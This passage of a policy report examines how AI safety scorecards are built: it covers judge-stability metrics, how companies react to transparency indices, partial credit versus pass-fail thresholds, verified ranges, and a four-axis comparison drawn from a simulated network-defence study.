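| Δ | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| U | 30% | 43% |
| Policy Invariance Score | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The judge's score falls even though the judge has become more stable and nothing about it has got worse. The theorem still holds because one of the three parts rose. The travel agent's filter lost points in much the same way. Dividing by the number of clear comparisons instead of the number of flips would fix the score. Both columns would then have 10% (30 ÷ 300) in place of U, and the score would rise from 0.72 to 0.82.

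The choice of denominator also affects a published result. GPT-5.6 Sol flipped no more often after rewordings than when rereading the same text, but U alone lowered its score to 0.54, which the researchers label "Fragile".

### How companies respond to being scored

A strictly monotone rating gives credit for every step, including the easy ones. On the repaired scorecard, each step adds 6.25 points, so a lab can gain as much from adding one line to a policy, if that raises its incident reporting score from 0 to 25, as from a year of work on security.

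Existing scorecards give such credit. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 43% for transparency about evaluation results because it was "aiming" to tell governments when a dangerous model posed a material risk to public safety, though it had not committed to publishing the results. One of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators is whether a company filled in the Institute's own survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition. The survey produces useful evidence, so filling it in may be an easy step worth rewarding.

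The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the best evidence on how AI companies react to a rating. The average score was 37 in the first edition, published in October 2023. For the second, seven months later, the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, and the average rose to 58. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company that appeared in both editions published some. In 2025, Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores before publication. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures.

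So companies do respond, at least when answering takes a few emails. It is less clear whether they respond usefully, and this evidence doesn't measure whether any of them became safer. The earlier editions gave points for disclosures that the researchers later judged worthless, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation", and the 2025 edition tightened those indicators. Much of the new information in 2024 also came from companies describing what they already did.

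Companies can also stop cooperating. The number that submitted reports fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. One that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Five of the biggest American developers ranked in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If they're right, giving more credit for partial steps would mostly move companies out of the bottom places.

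### Would a strict threshold push harder?

Partial credit might also let a company stop partway. Suppose a full score is worth 10 to a company in reputation, and a safeguard of strength s (from 0 to 1) costs it 8s². If credit is proportional to strength, the company gains most by stopping at 0.63. If it gets full credit at 0.9 or above and none below, it will build to 0.9, since that costs 6.5 and earns 10.

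A company with twice the costs builds to 0.31 with proportional credit but builds nothing with the threshold, because reaching 0.9 would cost it 13. In this invented case, the threshold gets more safety than proportional credit does from the lower-cost company, but none from the higher-cost one.

Labs can also move real thresholds. A promise to pause when a model gets too dangerous is about as strict as a safety commitment can be, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs. Axios wrote that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

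Raters can use both a threshold and a continuous score. The threshold can determine whether a company may release a model, while the score records the company's progress. The threshold remains binding as long as nobody accepts a good score as a substitute for passing.

### Paying for results

One answer to easy commitments is to weight each indicator by how much risk it removes. Weng and colleagues propose something like this for their own weights, which they chose by judgment. They would measure each judge's real errors separately, find the weights that best predict those errors, and test those weights on judges and policies left out of the calculation.

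This method won't work for company scorecards yet. With nine companies and 37 indicators, many sets of weights would fit any outcome equally well, and nobody has a measured outcome for catastrophic risk. Even with good data, no fixed weight would suit a safeguard that works only in combination, like the monitor that needs someone on duty. The method is more realistic for agents, because researchers can switch a defence on and off and count the attacks.

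A rater could also use verification, counting only verified practice towards the low end of a company's range and letting claims raise the high end. A company that claims 80 for security but has outside confirmation of only 30 would get a range of 30 to 80. An unsupported promise then couldn't improve a company's rank, and a company with real but secret defences could show them to an auditor without publishing them.

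Crediting safeguards only after someone checks them deliberately brings back a flat region, where a real but unchecked safeguard earns nothing in the ranking. Checking costs money, which favours large companies, and the auditor may depend on the company for business. In its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute asks whether outside evaluators have financial, governance or commercial ties to the company they test.

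### Four axes and no total

The last objection is that a single number may not be worth repairing. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) makes a comparison without one, using a simulated attack on a network of five machines. The defender must keep at least three machines running and never let both the database and its backup be compromised or destroyed. The researchers first compute, over all 150,000 states of the game, whether the defender can always follow these rules. They then train an attacker and a defender against each other, allowing the defender only moves that follow the rules.

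They report four measures, each from 0 to 1 with higher being better:

- Winning fraction is the share of positions not yet in violation from which the defender can guarantee safety.
- Steepness is how concentrated the remaining positions are by their distance from a violation.
- Latitude is the average share of the defender's actions that are safe to take.
- Dominance is the average share of machines that stay clean in play.

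They tested the reference network and four variants. The averages in the last column were calculated for this report.

| Network | Winning fraction | Steepness | Latitude | Dominance | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.475 | 0.510 | 0.718 | 0.539 | 0.560 |
| Many more connections | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.707 | 0.227 | 0.478 |
| Attacker can destroy without limit | 0.411 | 0.468 | 0.463 | 0.475 | 0.454 |
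| Only two machines must keep running | 0.679 | 0.617 | 0.818 | 0.779 | 0.723 |
| Forgotten bypass connection removed | 0.477 | 0.524 | 0.733 | 0.807 | 0.635 |

All five networks pass the first test, so a pass-or-fail rating would treat them as equal, even though the defender keeps 80.7% of machines clean in the network with the bypass removed and 22.7% in the network with the extra connections. Those two networks are nearly the same on the first three measures.

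An average hides this. It ranks the heavily connected network above the one facing an unlimited attacker, although the second keeps twice as many machines clean. It also ranks first the network whose safety rule the researchers had relaxed. Hsain and Almuhammadi point out that this network scores high partly because its rule is easier to keep. Reporting the axes separately doesn't solve that problem, because the relaxed rule raises all four scores, so readers still need to know that the rule changed.

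The researchers reject a weighted sum because it would discard the relationships between the measures. They lose little by this, because in seven of the ten pairs one network is better on all four measures, and any positive weights would give the same order. For instance, the network without the bypass is better than the reference network on every measure. In the other three pairs, the choice depends on what the network's owner cares about.

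Company scorecards would leave more pairs undecided if they compared all 37 indicators instead of four measures or six domains. Dropping the total also doesn't stop readers from averaging the grades themselves, which Alaga and colleagues expected them to do. Nobody can inspect the weights a reader uses in their head, but anyone can at least apply the test at the start of this section to a published formula.
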